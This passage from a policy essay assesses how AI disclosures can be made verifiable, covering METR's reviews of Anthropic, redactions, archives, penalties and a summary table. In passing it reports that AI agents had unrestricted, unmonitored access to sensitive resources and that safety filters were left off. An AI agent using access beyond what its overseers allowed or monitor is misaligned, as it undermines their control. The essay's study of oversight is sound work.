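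In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators stated that no redacted information was important to their conclusions except where they noted it. This lets readers tell a harmless redaction from one that hides the main evidence, without seeing the redacted text. Such a statement takes almost no effort to include and could become standard.

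Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify. Cotra thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence instead, so that outside scientists could draw their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluators had done a good job. General claims are a problem for every scheme in this field, since an auditor checking whether an agency's safeguards are "appropriate", for example, can only offer an opinion.

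### Who checks the reviewer?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that auditor independence rules would disqualify an accountant with comparable ties. METR is also small, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

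METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it made no redactions. The terms have since improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company can't veto publication of their risk analyses. But Anthropic offered these terms voluntarily, and developers with more to hide can decline to do the same. A government that wants reliable verification therefore has to require access by law, as the EU has begun to do.

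Bommasani and colleagues, whose report shaped California's approach, also recommended legal "safe harbors" for outside evaluators, who might otherwise risk a lawsuit for testing a model without permission, and protection for whistleblowers. An employee may know that a safeguard failed even if no document given to a reviewer mentions it.

METR's deep assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it yearly at 12 developers would take about seven full-time staff. Governments and companies could easily afford that if they could find people with the skills. The same effort on each of the 1,450 entries in the Dutch register would take more than 800 staff. Auditors of government AI would have to sample entries, but even a sample can reveal a lot, as the Government Accountability Office's review of American inventories did.

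### One report for the regulator, another for the public

Some facts are too dangerous or too commercially valuable to publish. The usual solution is to give a regulator the full report and publish a shorter one, as the EU Code allows and China's filing system requires.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for cybersecurity specialists, notes that Anthropic describes some weaknesses in its defences only in the unredacted version of its August report. Publishing them would help attackers, at least until Anthropic had fixed them. But the monitoring examples that changed the METR reviewers' minds were also in the unpublished part. An organisation that decides for itself what is too sensitive to publish will be inclined to withhold whatever is embarrassing as well.

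The public version of a self-report is more useful if it marks every cut and gives a reason, such as security or trade secrets. Someone other than the author should confirm that the public version supports the same conclusions as the full text. Sensitivity often fades, so a regulator could also release each withheld passage after a fixed period unless the organisation shows that it is still dangerous.

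There is little evidence yet on whether regulators read the reports they receive. If they don't, the public gets less detail with no benefit in return. Collecting the full reports also puts many organisations' weaknesses in one place, which makes the regulator a good target for hackers.

### Keeping the old text

The Digital Transformation Agency's register links only to agencies' current statements, so it doesn't preserve the old ones. A regulator could solve this at almost no cost by keeping a dated copy of everything it receives. It shouldn't leave the job to the organizations that write the disclosures, because Anthropic's own site no longer had the earlier versions of the framework that California can enforce.

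Archives let readers see drift, and can also let them see when an organisation corrects itself. In February 2026 Anthropic rated one kind of risk from its models as very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later discovered it had left its filters off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. In August it admitted that the February report had not considered those platforms, and raised the February rating to low. A reader with both reports can see what Anthropic believed at the time and why it was wrong.

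Zhu's proposed list of changes would save readers from making the comparison themselves, but they would still need the archive to catch any change the author left off the list.

### Penalties and candour

Australian agencies face no consequences for a poor transparency statement. Weatherall and colleagues add that courts probably couldn't help, because Australian judges have traditionally been reluctant to grant a remedy when an agency breaches a policy rather than a law. Fines wouldn't suit every case, because when one part of government fines another, the same taxpayers pay and collect. A public note of non-compliance, or a refusal to approve spending until a department has published its records, would be more likely to embarrass the person responsible.

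Fines matter more to companies, but they may also be one reason OpenAI's compliance framework was so cautious. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a similar complaint about Anthropic by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. He said the company was the first to supplement its voluntary policy with a weaker compliance framework, one with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

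The August risk report, which Anthropic's voluntary policy requires, was far more candid. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists some of the failures the company admitted, including that AI agents had unrestricted and unmonitored access to sensitive resources and that Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. A company that expected a fine for each admission would probably have disclosed less.

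Penalties can also encourage disclosure. American companies list bad news in their annual reports partly because shareholders can sue over what they leave out. The effect of a penalty depends on which behaviour carries the greater risk. If the law punishes only broken promises, lawyers will advise companies to make fewer of them. A law that also punishes omissions and sets a minimum level of detail makes vagueness risky too.

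Regulators can treat a failure more leniently if the organisation reports it first, as American aviation regulators have done for decades. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional breach of the rules to a confidential system run by NASA usually avoids a penalty. An AI version would need limits, because a developer shouldn't be able to release a dangerous model and escape punishment by confessing. Nobody has tested where those limits should lie.

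### Small agencies

Every feature described so far adds work, and a small office may have only one person who deals with AI, for a few hours a week. If the form is too long for that person to complete, the office will copy its answers or have a language model write them.

Governments can reduce the reporting work without losing much information. An agency that doesn't use AI could file a single sentence saying so, as 14 Australian bodies more or less did. If eighty agencies use the same Microsoft product, the central government could describe it once and ask each agency only what its staff do with it. The questions about errors and appeals could apply only to systems that affect people outside the agency.

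Agencies may claim exemptions for too many systems, as some American agencies may have done when they decided that systems weren't high-impact after all. Each exemption therefore needs a short public reason specific to the system, and a reviewer should check some of these reasons each year.

### If nobody reads the report

Most of these remedies assume that someone reads the disclosures, and many AI disclosures have almost no readers. Requiring publication can still be worthwhile, partly because Nieuwenhuizen's interviews suggest it has a disciplining effect on officials.

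A report that nobody reads at first may still be read later. If the Boat Licensing Office turns out to have wrongly refused hundreds of applicants, investigators will want to know what the office claimed about its safeguards two years earlier. A dated statement that officers read every refusal would then be important evidence, and officials who know this may take more care.

Both arguments depend on what the form asks. If an office pastes in a paragraph about its commitment to responsible AI, neither the office nor an inquiry that finds the paragraph learns anything. If officials can complete a form without looking anything up, and nobody reads the result, the government should change the form or abolish it.

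In the table below, "borrowed" means that the main evidence comes from other kinds of disclosure.

| Feature | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence | Tested on AI disclosures? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact questions | Literal compliance | Weak | Yes, on a few forms | Staff time, especially where nobody has kept count |
| Names, numbers and thresholds | Claims that nobody can check | Moderate | Borrowed from annual reports | May help cheats, attackers or competitors |
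| Public letters from a regulator | Generic answers that go unchallenged | Moderate | Borrowed, with a few informal AI cases | Skilled readers |
| A separate heading for generic text | Facts lost among padding | Weak | Borrowed from annual reports | Very little |
| Fixed fields | Missing answers and answers that readers can't compare | Moderate for exposing gaps, weak for consistency | Yes, and on platforms' moderation records | Forms that miss new risks |
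| Outside review with unpublished evidence | Specific text that gives a misleading picture | Moderate, but mostly from one developer | Yes | Scarce experts and access to secrets |
| A fuller report to the regulator | Details too sensitive to publish | Weak | Yes, in a few cases | The public has to trust the regulator |
| Archived versions | Lost or silently revised text | Strong for detecting changes | Yes | Very little |
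| Itemised changes | Revisions that readers can't follow | Weak | Yes, in eight companies' accounts at most | The author's time |
| Penalties | Missing reports and false statements | Mixed | Mostly borrowed, with early signs from California | More cautious wording |
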